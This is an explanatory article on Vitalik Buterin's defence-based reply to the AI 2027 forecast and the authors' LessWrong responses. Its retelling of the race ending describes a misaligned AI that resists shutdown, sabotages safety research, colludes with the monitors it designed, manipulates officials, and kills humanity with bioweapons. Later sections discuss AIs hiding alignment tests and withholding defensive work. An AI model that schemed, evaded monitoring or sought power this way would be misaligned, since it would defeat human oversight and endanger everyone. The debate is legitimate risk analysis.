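# Vitalik Buterin's response to the AI 2027 scenario, and the authors' replies

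## The AI 2027 scenario and the part that Buterin disputes

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. The story starts with the unreliable AI assistants of 2025 and reaches superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, by the end of 2027. It has two endings, and in one of them a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030. On 10 July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published a reply arguing that killing almost everyone would be far harder than *AI 2027* suggests, because defenders would get powerful AI too. Kokotajlo answered on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, that the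 strongest AIs would all be on one side.

In a shorter scenario written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo foresaw AI models reasoning step by step in text, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander, a blogger, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his site Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who missed the date could mistake the scenario for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. According to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Kokotajlo risked losing millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Among his co-authors, Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. Alexander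 rewrote the group's material in a livelier style.

The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people. The scenario had readers well outside the field, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### The race ending, step by step

AI 2027 follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain, the leading AI company in the United States, and DeepCent, the leading one in China. OpenBrain builds AIs to do AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of OpenBrain's model Agent-2, but China remains short of chips. By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and has 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20%.

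By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a new model, Agent-4, at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that rate, a two-month lead, which would be narrow in an ordinary industry, equals more than eight years of research at the old human pace. AI 2027 predicts, however, that Agent-4's design will soon run into its limits.

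Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. AI 2027 attributes this to how OpenBrain trains it. Nearly all of the training rewards success at hard tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It regards the company's written rules much as a chief executive might regard red tape. Because open defiance would get it retrained, it does most of what people ask, but it secretly sabotages the small share of safety research that might expose it and plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

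In September 2027, OpenBrain's older model Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, as if the noise were interfering with deliberate sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover where the work gives no reason for them. This isn't proof, since the probes are prone to false alarms. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and after a public outcry the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives.

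The two endings split at the committee's decision. In the race ending, the members vote 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. The company does some quick retraining, which removes the warning signs but not their cause.

Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 around a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, which in practice means gathering power and removing threats. By November, OpenBrain has 400,000 copies of Agent-5 working inside the company. Older models still monitor Agent-5, but Agent-4 is colluding with it, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. China's leader, frightened by his experts' argument that the AIs are misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. The US President refuses because America is winning.

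In December 2027, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get access to Agent-5, and most of them talk to it for hours every day. The authors deliberately don't give it the power to talk anyone into anything. It lobbies, trades favours and gives better advice than any human adviser, and they say the plot would still work if it were only as politically skilled as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 might already be able to stage a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps earning their trust. AI 2027 calls this "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future.

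By mid-2028 Agent-5 completely controls OpenBrain's computers, and officials almost always do as it recommends. DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments open special economic zones where the AIs plan the factories and direct human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month, and most of their new capacity goes into building more factories.

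In 2029 the arms race ends in a treaty that the AIs themselves propose. Both countries agree to replace their systems with one jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, supposedly designed to act for everyone's good. The compromise is genuine, but it is between the two misaligned AIs, and once Consensus-1 is running it has no rival. Life is good for most people. Most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and people who have lost their jobs live on a generous basic income. Everyone knows that the AIs would win any fight. Consensus-1 waits, because each month of consolidation raises its chance of success.

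By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into land where people live. It builds around them for about three months, then in mid-2030 releases a dozen slow, silent biological weapons in major cities. It lets them infect nearly everyone and sets them off with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

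About two and a half years separate the loss of control from the killing, and much of the later argument between Buterin and Kokotajlo is about that interval. Consensus-1 takes power through office politics, lobbying and military contracts, long before it uses the biological attack to remove people who have become an obstacle. Someone could therefore show that the attack would fail without disproving the scenario's account of 2027. But if some government or city in 2030 still had working defences that Consensus-1 could not switch off, then humans had not lost control as completely as the scenario requires.

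In the slowdown ending, as the AI 2027 summary describes it, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model whose written reasoning people can follow. The government pools the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers, and the combined project builds a superintelligence that serves a small committee of company leaders and officials. The committee uses its power in a largely benign way, and its AI gives China's weaker, misaligned superintelligence resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

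The authors recommend neither course as a plan, though they think slowing down is the better choice. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way the same starting point could leave people in charge. They also concede that their forecast is less well grounded as the story goes on. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extend measured trends. From October 2027, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

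### When the authors expected it, then and now

The title has misled many readers about the forecast. The authors regarded 2027 as the single most likely year for AI of this kind, the mode of their probability distribution. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance, were somewhat later. The median is later than the mode when a forecaster thinks an event could easily take much longer than the most likely case but could hardly come much sooner. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, only faster and more cheaply, was 2030, while the scenario has one in March 2027. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), an interview podcast on AI safety, Lifland said that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

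The forecasts have since moved later and then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released at the end of that year, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind the scenario did. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions with events and estimated real progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. It counted as a clear miss the prediction that the Chinese government would start merging its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, which apparently had not happened.

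The latest forecast, from 10 November 2026, has much shorter timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather do research with AI and no human researchers than with the best human team in the world and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. They changed their forecasts because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On those figures, AI's contribution to AI research is five months ahead of the scenario.

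The group published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought these very unlikely to overturn its main conclusions. Other forecasters revised their views after the same report, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their reactions and those of many sceptics. The November forecast concerns the automation of research, which the scenario places in August 2027. It does not bear directly on whether a misaligned AI could then take over or could kill everyone, the questions Buterin took up.

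### Buterin and his objection

Buterin is best known for Ethereum, a public network that runs programs and records transactions without a central operator. Since 2023 he has also promoted a programme for technology that he calls d/acc, short for "defensive acceleration", though the d also stands for "decentralised" and "differential". It aims to speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power in whoever runs them. The programme is based on the offence-defence balance, which describes whether causing harm in a given domain is easier or harder than preventing it. If a new virus is cheap to make and a vaccine is slow and costly, the balance favours attackers. Clean indoor air would shift it towards defenders. Followers of d/acc believe that people can shift the balance by choosing what to build first.

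Most critics of *AI 2027* had attacked its speed. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin disputes neither the timeline nor whether superintelligent AI is dangerous by default, and he assumes for the sake of argument that the AI is both very powerful and hostile. He does expect superhuman AI later than 2027, and he says that his arguments get stronger the longer it takes. They must also get weaker if it arrives sooner, and the authors' November 2026 forecast, if it is right, leaves less time to put any defence in place. Buterin has a partial answer to this. He agrees that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy on a short timeline in the world of 2025, but technology in the scenario leaps far ahead within four years, and he wants to judge the defenders by the standards of that world.

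Buterin mainly objects that in AI 2027 the leading AI's economic and destructive power becomes "godlike" while everyone else's capacity to produce and to defend stays roughly where it was. He finds this incompatible with the scenario's own infographic, in which cures for cancer and ageing, along with mind uploading, are available by 2029, more than a year before engineered diseases wipe out the human race.

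## Buterin's case: defenders would get powerful AI too

Vitalik Buterin argues that a society that understands the human body well enough to cure ageing could also protect it from infection. He admits that large parts of government still run on pen and paper, but AI 2027 lists nanobots and Dyson swarms (clouds of solar collectors around the sun) as emerging technology by 2030, and an economy close to building those would have little trouble refitting offices and schools. He reasons that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in those buildings.

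This assumes the second-strongest AI isn't far behind. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI's power grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. In his worst case, somebody makes a sudden leap, such as nanotechnology or a hundredfold increase in computing power, uses it to find all the other improvements first, and takes over.

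In the scenario, DeepCent is two months behind the leader, and how large a capability gap that creates depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 12% ahead and stays there. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same two months make the leader four times as capable. Buterin's case therefore holds up under steady growth but weakens as growth speeds up. He accepts this in his reply to AI 2027, where he calls defence unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up.

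### Disease

Buterin starts with the biological attack that kills almost everyone in the race ending. He thinks technologies already under development in 2025 would make such a clean victory much less realistic.

Filters, ventilation and UVC (short-wave ultraviolet light) remove or inactivate pathogens in indoor air whether or not anyone knows about an outbreak. Passive testing would tell people within hours that they were infected, without their having to seek out a test. To detect new viruses, Buterin wants sensors that sequence whatever genetic material is in the environment, because PCR tests detect only sequences that their designers already know. He also hopes for ways to strengthen the immune system that are safer, more general and easier to make locally than the Covid vaccines. Humans evolved when there were 8 million of them and they lived mostly outdoors, so he expects some easy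 gains from adapting the body to crowded indoor life.

He estimates that these measures together would cut the R0 of airborne diseases "by perhaps 10-20x". R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune, and below 1 an outbreak dies out. His example multiplies a factor of 4 from better air, 3 from infected people learning at once that they should quarantine, and 1.5 from a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways:

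4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. Epidemiologists usually put the R0 of measles between 12 and 18. If it is 15, the measures have to cut transmission more than 15-fold to stop the spread, so his claim holds only in the upper half of the range he gives for that reduction.

| Assumption | Total cut in transmission | Resulting R0 for a disease as contagious as measles |
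|---|---|---|
| Top of Buterin's range | 20-fold | 0.75 |
| His three example factors | 18-fold | 0.83 |
| Bottom of his range | 10-fold | 1.5 |
| Better air reaches only half of transmission | 7.2-fold | 2.1 |
| Nobody has a test for the pathogen yet | 6-fold | 2.5 |

The benefit of clean air depends heavily on how much transmission it reaches. Suppose that half of all transmission happens in places with clean air, and the other half in homes, buses and bars that nobody has refitted. The remaining transmission is then 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 0.625 of the original, so the factor for air falls from 4 to 1.6. Even if better filters stopped every infection in the refitted half, the factor would be only 2, and measles' R0 would still be about 1.7. With Buterin's other two factors unchanged, clean air has to reach about 93% of transmission to bring measles' R0 below 1.

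Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, so that each measure works equally well on whatever transmission the others leave, and this may not hold. When people who test positive go home, much of the remaining spread is inside households, where filters in offices and trains do nothing. The last row of the table leaves out the factor for testing because testing requires a test that detects the pathogen, and so does nothing against a new virus until sequencing has detected it.

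An R0 below 1 prevents an epidemic but does not protect people from the initial release. At 0.83, each person the attacker infects directly leads to an average of six infections, including their own. An attacker with enough drones or aerosol sprayers could make up for poor transmission by infecting more people at the start. Consensus-1 also releases a dozen biological agents at once, and the defences would have to work against each of them, including any designed to spread better than measles.

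Using twelve weapons also gives defenders more chances to notice one. Consensus-1 needs its weapons to infect nearly everyone before anybody raises the alarm. If each weapon had only a one in five chance of early detection, and the chances were independent, defenders would have a 93% chance of catching at least one, and would then know to look for others. Buterin thinks enough real-time sequencing would make it very doubtful that a silent weapon could reach the whole world. He says sequencing would even catch pandemics and chemicals that are dangerous only in combination.

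By his rough estimates, which he calls far from the theoretical optimum, fairly ordinary technology could bring the worst known airborne diseases close to the threshold, with little margin for an engineered one. For more margin, he turns to the technology in the scenario itself. He would expect people to have microscopic filters in the nose and lungs by mid-2030, more than a year after the scenario's cure for ageing, and an automatic process that works out how to tune the immune system against a newly discovered pathogen. He finds it implausible that nobody would have a wearable device that prints and injects protective substances in real time. Better manufacturing would let towns make such things without global supply chains. If mind uploading is available, people could move into robot bodies and keep a backup on Mars, in a robot of a different brand.

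These arguments don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones, which are available from 2029 in AI 2027, or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). Buterin says neither could produce the kind of sudden, clean victory the scenario describes, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them by similar means. He gives no figures for either.

### How much defence would be enough

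Buterin argues that a high probability of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. He doesn't claim that humans would win. He expects an all-out biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous for humans whatever they do, except perhaps if they upload their minds.

The more Consensus-1 stands to lose from a failed attack, the surer of success it should be before attacking. If it would lose nine times as much from a failed attack as it would gain from a successful one, it should attack only if it is more than 90% sure of success. By 2030 in the story it already runs the economy, and it kills people because they are in the way of its building work, so the gain looks small beside the possible loss. But the loss is large only if the survivors could do Consensus-1 serious damage, and Buterin doesn't explain how they would. A patient AI might also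 put off the attack until it had found a way around the defences.

A few hobbyists with good filters would not save a population, and Buterin sets three preconditions for defence on a larger scale. First, local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, including protection against germs and drones, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Second, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack the defences of every other country, city or security zone and switch them off immediately. Third, it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to make the effort to defend themselves.

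Buterin's argument requires all of these at the same time, but not everywhere. If some cities stayed independent and kept their sensors working, the attack would partly fail even if Consensus-1 controlled most governments and had broken into most networks.

Buterin thinks local control could go either way. Some countries have police forces under strong national command and others have local ones, but today's arrangements may not matter much if physical security has to change rapidly for the age of AI. Governments could lazily all depend on Palantir, the American data analytics company, or they could choose open-source systems and develop some of the technology locally. He says they simply have to choose well, but gives no reason to expect that they will. He argues at more length about hacking and persuasion, because pessimists tend to treat both as lost causes.

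### Software

Buterin expects cybersecurity to strongly favour defence over offence in the long run. Many security professionals are less optimistic, and believe that the best anyone can do is patch bugs quickly and deter attackers by stockpiling vulnerabilities to use against them. The television series *Battlestar Galactica* shows an extreme version of the pessimistic view, in which a cyberattack disables almost every human ship at once and spares only those without networked technology.

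As evidence, Buterin extrapolates a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code for software written with the best security techniques. He took the trend from a survey by GPT Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, which is thin support for such an important claim. The trend also doesn't cover the software most hospitals and power stations run. Even at one bug per 10,000 lines, a system of a million lines would have 100, and an attacker may need only one. Buterin therefore also counts on developers to keep shrinking the part of a system that has to be trustworthy, and to put the rest in sandboxes, confined environments that stop a break-in from spreading.

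Buterin's better argument is that defenders could find bugs before attackers do. He concedes that if only the attacker has a superintelligent bug-finder, it will find many bugs in the short term. But if such tools are openly available, developers can run them automatically on each code change before release, so an attacker with a similar tool gets only code that the developer's AI has already searched. AI can also help with formal verification, which is mathematically proving that a program meets its specification.

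Buterin still expects two kinds of bug to survive. Human intentions are complicated, so a program can meet its specification exactly and still not do what people wanted. And where security isn't critical, companies will probably use better tools to write more code or cut budgets instead of making the same code safer. He thinks neither exception applies to the machines that keep people alive. But Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, treats the gap between specification and intention as a general limit on securing software.

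Secure software also needs a trustworthy chip to run on. Buterin points to IRIS, a current effort to make hardware easier to verify, and wants manufacturers of critical components to design their production lines around verification. He expects AI-driven automation to make this much easier.

Buterin also has an answer for readers who find this too optimistic. By the end of the scenario's race, 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI are thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Either they can write code without serious security flaws, in which case secure defences are possible, or they can't, in which case superintelligence is much weaker than AI 2027 assumes. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks secure code is impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that the defenders would get the code. An AI able to write it could keep it for its own systems, and if the AI were hostile, its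 skill wouldn't make a city that accepted its software any safer.

### Persuasion

Defences are also useless if people don't want them. Buterin worries that an AI might convince a critical mass of the public that there is nothing to defend against, and that anyone who tries to protect a community is a criminal.

He proposes two remedies. The first is a more varied information ecosystem, so that no single platform or AI reaches everyone. He thinks the internet has been slowly fragmenting since Twitter's decline, and he welcomes this even though the process is chaotic. The second is a personal AI that runs on the user's own device and is explicitly loyal to the user. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone and checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. Such tools have a natural market because they protect people from scams. With a good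 enough version, a person facing a superhuman persuader would have the help of an analyser only slightly less intelligent than the persuader.

The weaker AI could plausibly be enough here. Spotting a false claim or a manipulative appeal may be easier than inventing one, and the analyser only has to warn the user. It is harder to ensure that the analyser is loyal, since the user has to know that neither its developer nor another AI has tampered with it. Running it locally helps protect against later interference, but not against a flaw built in during training.

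Buterin admits that getting such tools to everyone would be very hard on the scenario's timeline. But everything important in AI 2027 happens within one election cycle and depends on a fairly small number of politicians, civil servants and company staff, including programmers, so he suggests it might be enough to equip them. In his experience, many such people already consult several AIs when they make decisions. Equipping them is a much smaller task, but consulting several AIs helps only if they are independent of one another, and in the scenario the officials' favourite adviser is Agent-5 itself.

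### What he would do about it

Buterin describes the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else as "a knob" that people can turn up or down through what they build and allow. The policies he derives from this partly overlap with the usual ones in AI safety.

Buterin still wants to slow down superintelligent AI. He thinks its arrival would be less risky in 10 years than in 3, and less risky still in 30, because society would have more time to prepare. He was glad that the US rejected a 10-year ban on state-level AI regulation, but after the failure of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, he was less sure what should come next. He thinks an international treaty on the most advanced hardware would be the least intrusive and most robust method. The technology that makes chips verifiable for defenders would also help inspectors check that countries were keeping to the treaty. He sees military-adjacent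 actors as the main source of risk and expects them to press hard for an exemption. If they got one, progress limited to the military might be worse than having no treaty.

He also supports transparency rules for AI companies, and alignment research as long as it doesn't slide into making AI more capable.

Buterin disagrees with many safety advocates about open weights, which anyone can download and run. Opponents of open weights often assume that defence is hopeless and that a well-meaning developer must therefore reach superintelligence before anyone dangerous does. If defence is possible as long as others keep up, spreading the technology makes people safer by preserving a balance of power. Buterin does not go so far as to claim that open-sourcing the work makes it good to speed up the most advanced AI. He also supports initiatives such as Public AI, which aim to make AI widely available,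 partly so that the people who run infrastructure can use new capabilities quickly.

Buterin opposes a race to build one dominant AI because nobody would have the means to resist it if it turned out to be misaligned. He therefore rejects the arguments that US companies must beat China and that well-meaning people should join the leading company to help it win. He thinks the danger is greater if politics ties the AI closely to the military, since many alignment methods would then be less likely to work. He is also dissatisfied with the slowdown ending, because success there requires the US to slow down voluntarily at a critical moment, and human survival still depends afterwards on a single superintelligent mind staying aligned.

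Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to hunting down all the wolves. Finding and stopping every possible attacker may take a dominant power with universal surveillance, and a hostile AI that captured such a system could turn it against the people it was supposed to protect. Clean air and secure software are much harder to turn into weapons. Buterin (2023) had already argued in *My techno-optimism* that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead in the right direction. He calls his arguments speculative and warns against treating either them or the details of AI 2027 as near-certain when deciding how to act.

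### His later argument against "Plan C"

In November 2026 Buterin returned to the question of a dominant AI in an argument with Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027. Alexander had criticised SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the idea that people who believe their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit and tell governments and the media why. He wanted to keep open what he calls Plan C, in which the companies that take alignment seriously build as large a lead as they can, pause just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, use the lead to make one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, points out that Alexander still supports a global pause, his Plan A.

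In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) says Plan C amounts in practice to the openly nationalistic case for winning the AI race, though Alexander puts it more wisely and with better intentions. In both, people who are sure they are the good guys accelerate so that the bad guys don't get there first. Buterin takes his moral objection from an older essay in which Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, unlike violence, which works equally well for both sides. Buterin wants people to follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, and he considers Plan C the exact opposite.

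EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin expects companies to race one another if several adopt the plan. Each might see the others' faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though all claimed to be protecting the public. He also doubts that a leader could keep control under such pressure, or that developers can separate an AI's capabilities from its safety. The large companies' plans for sharing the gains focus on their own countries and include no enforceable promise to anyone else.

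In his 2025 post, Buterin mainly feared that a single dominant AI might be misaligned. He now also objects to the power that a small group of executives and officials would have if the AI obeyed them. One of his new proposals is a "transparent sandbox" that would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions, so that no one organisation held the whole model. In 2025 he relied on rivals to keep up with the leader, whereas here several parties would share control of the leading AI. That would make it harder for one company or government to seize the model, but it would not stop a misaligned AI that had won over all the parties.

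EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that Buterin still favours public access to model weights, along with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. He argues that open weights, including those from Chinese companies, reduce the advantage of closed models and give more people defensive tools. He holds these views with "medium confidence", and thinks anyone more confident than that about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

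## The authors' reply: the strongest AIs would all be on one side

The day after Buterin's essay appeared, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and commented on it passage by passage. He agrees with much of it. He accepts that longer timelines would leave more room to develop and deploy defensive technology. He also agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, including biological weapons, and that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. He accepts that hostility to open-source AI is risky and shares Buterin's worry about treating a single dominant AI as the only path forward.

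Kokotajlo also concedes a gut feeling that real events would be "a lot less... clean" than the ending, and says the authors were under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He can imagine a messy war in place of the silent attack, but he doubts it would save anyone. He argues that by then the first superintelligence would have the trust of both the company that built it and the US government, and would be more skilled than its opponents and in a stronger position.

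In his 2026 interview on AXRP, Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone at under 50%, and said many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would slow the AI's building work only a little, so even a very slight concern for humans might lead it to spare them. Whether or not the AI kills everyone, he places the point of no return in late 2027.

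Kokotajlo thinks he may disagree with only one of Buterin's policy recommendations, the preference for armouring the sheep over hunting the wolves. He would also choose armour where it works. But he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can give everyone adequate body armour, and he puts superintelligence in the same category. He thinks the world may be able to live with weaker misaligned AIs, but the most powerful ones have to be aligned.

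### Who would build the defences

Buterin had called it inconsistent for AI 2027 to include a cure for ageing while everyone's defences don't improve. Kokotajlo sees no contradiction, because nearly all the AIs that develop the new technologies belong to OpenBrain or DeepCent. The race ending doesn't describe what happens to the other companies, but Kokotajlo imagines that in 2028 the leaders buy them, partner with them or drive them out of business. Once only two centres of power remain, their AIs make a deal that excludes the rest of the world.

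Kokotajlo would expect the protective wearable Buterin describes if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones. But if every superintelligence is misaligned, he argues, the only developers able to make the device have a reason to make it badly. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made the same objection and added that even hundreds of leading companies might not help, because they would all train their AIs on similar data with similar methods.

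Buterin's personal AIs have to be loyal to their users, but in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Kokotajlo accepts that academics or a minor company might work out in 2028 how to align an AI of roughly human ability. He thinks this would come too late, and that OpenBrain's AIs might hinder the work with regulation and distractions. Buterin's fallback of equipping only the key officials has the same problem. Kokotajlo answers that only DeepCent could supply a strong enough analyser, but its AI is also misaligned, and American leaders would not and should not trust a Chinese analyser.

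Lifland thinks it matters more whether people could learn to *evaluate* alignment in 2028 than whether they could build an aligned AI themselves. To make their successors loyal, the misaligned AIs need a way to check an AI's goals, and they have to keep humans from discovering it. Lifland thinks a superintelligence could probably manage this, but for AIs only somewhat smarter than people, hiding such a method for a long time might be a serious constraint. A working test would be very useful to Buterin's defenders, who could use it to determine whose software and sensors were safe to install.

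### Six months behind

Kokotajlo fears that a surviving rival with an aligned AI would still lose if it were six months behind, because the stronger AI could find a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader the whole time AI was rapidly improving itself. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. At least one of the close rivals would also need an aligned AI. Kokotajlo expects the alignment tax, the time or capability a developer gives up to align its AI, to be more than three months, so a company that started level with OpenBrain and did the alignment work properly would fall too far behind to be much help.

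Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, replied that a six-month lag seems fine, since building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. The scenario's dates support this. OpenBrain has Agent-5 by November 2027, so a company six months behind on the same path would have an equivalent by May 2028, two years before the attack. In those six months, OpenBrain could do research that would have taken about 26 years at the old speed, if it kept up its September 2027 pace, but building factories and robots from the resulting designs would still take time.

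Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends mostly on what the leader does with its head start. A rival that the leader has bought or deprived of chips would have no AI of its own by May 2028. On AXRP, Lifland described two ways this could happen. Chips are worth more to whoever has the better AI, so the leader may be able to buy them from companies that have fallen behind. And if the government comes to rely on one company's AI, that company can probably crush competitors whose AIs are nearly as good. But he also said that a close race now looks more likely than it did when the authors began writing, because computing power is less concentrated than they expected. Several strong companies could check one another, though they might also race harder.

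Kokotajlo accepts that Buterin's preconditions could prevent an instant, total victory, but he doesn't accept that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. Even if a country such as France kept its independence and its power grid withstood every hacking attempt, it would still need an army that could defeat the robots and drones that the two largest economies had been mass-producing.

Lukas Finnveden, another AI safety researcher in the thread, pointed out that Buterin's first precondition was meant to deal with this. If Consensus-1 doesn't control all the security forces, it may not have a unified military even inside the United States. Finnveden doubted that AI-run police could resist the national military, but suggested pushing for military units that run on different companies' AIs, which the government might want anyway. Kokotajlo agreed that the US could arm itself in a way that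 would be safe even if all of OpenBrain's AIs were misaligned. He predicted that it wouldn't, because doing so would slow the country down relative to China, and because its leaders decided in late 2027 that the AIs were aligned and have seen only reassuring evidence since.

He also expects the AIs to steer the decision with superhuman political skill. His argument doesn't depend on this, since an ordinary lobbyist's skill is enough for the scenario's plot. This further weakens Buterin's case for analysers, because an analyser can warn an official about a lie or a manipulative appeal, but much of Agent-5's influence comes from giving advice that works.

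Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, said he had not yet read the post. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before they needed one.

### Whether people would notice, and whether they could bargain

An AI that holds back defensive research risks getting caught. Davidson imagined OpenBrain's staff, who presumably don't want to die, asking their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects while human experts drew up their own list of 50. If the experts had a great idea the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI to stop withholding ideas. He thought OpenBrain was unlikely to go to this much trouble.

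Kokotajlo compared OpenBrain's AIs to OpenAI. If outside experts listed the ten best things OpenAI could do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, quite possibly the company would be doing none of them. Few people would treat this as proof of bad intent, because they don't agree on what the company obviously ought to do. Similarly, OpenBrain's AIs could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the ones that would stop a takeover. Some employees would conclude that the AI was evil, but they could not persuade enough of the others.

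Finnveden thought the comparison depended on who was applying the pressure. A few nonprofits would barely move OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society together would have a substantial effect, and he thought OpenBrain's power over its own AIs was more like the second case. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain wanted the defences and distrusted Agent-5. He had been picturing leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees. The scenario allows for something in between, since the committee votes only 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. A list of suspiciously missing projects might have changed the two votes needed to reverse the majority.

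Finnveden raised another problem with relying on competition. If there were several superintelligences, all of them misaligned, they could probably join forces against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why they would side with each other when any of them could inform on the rest for a reward. Humans can back their promises with courts they are committed to upholding. An AI breaking the law to seize power is a less trustworthy partner, and revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win. Some AIs might also settle for little if extra resources mattered less and less to them.

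Finnveden favours offering deals, but he puts the chance that people would make a credible offer at under 50%, even if a large enough one would prevent a takeover. He expects the AIs to make sure each keeps some bargaining power after a takeover, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. Once AIs are far enough ahead, people could no longer judge which AIs were telling the truth about the others. Davidson agreed that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making deals and that humans might not, but he noted that only a few people need to back an offer. Finnveden replied that a few people could hardly guarantee an AI lasting legal rights.

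Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought no real deal was possible because people could neither verify nor enforce it, and the AI could rig any tool it gave them for doing so. This objection is weaker for an AI near human level, whose claims people might still be able to check, so if deals can work at all, they have to be made before AI becomes superintelligent.

### The challenge to write another scenario

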